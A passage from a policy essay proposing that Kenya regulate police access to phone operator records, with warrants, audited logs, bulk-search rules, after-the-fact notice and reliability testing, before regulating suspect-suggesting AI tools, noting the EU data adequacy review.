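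The remaining proposal is to regulate access to the data before regulating AI. The software can suggest no one without the operator's records, and a rule about those records works for a trained model, a hand-written program or a language model. Shabibi's case for looking past spyware to the phone network points the same way. A useful access law would need four parts:

1. A judge approves each police search, except in a genuine emergency.
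2. The operator logs every search, and an outside auditor compares the logs with the orders.
3. A search that compares many customers' records counts as access to all of them, even if the officer sees only ten names.
4. Police tell people afterwards, once notice would no longer harm the investigation.

Kenyan police are already supposed to get a court order, and in Mokaya's case they did not. Another law requiring orders could fail in the same way, so the audit matters more than the wording. The operator could also avoid the rule by running the analysis itself as fraud detection and giving the police a few names. A magistrate would then see only a normal request for those people's records. The law would therefore have to cover analysis that an operator does for the police and require detectives to disclose how they found a suspect.

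Access rules also don't cover whether a tool's suggestions are reliable. A judge who approves a co-movement search needs to know how many innocent people's phones it usually returns, which only testing can show. The most useful parts of the AI Bill for this tool are the assessment before use and the public register. Parliament could add both to an access law without creating a regulator for every AI product in Kenya. The ODPC or a specialist panel could then concentrate on the few systems that suggest suspects.

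Kenya also has a new outside incentive to tighten official access to personal data. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Kenya concluded talks with the EU on recognising its data protection as adequate, which would let personal data move freely between them. Before granting that status, the European Commission must examine how a country's public authorities can obtain personal data. The EU's highest court struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. A decision on Kenya would protect data arriving from Europe, not Kenyans' own call records, but the review would cover the same police and statutes.
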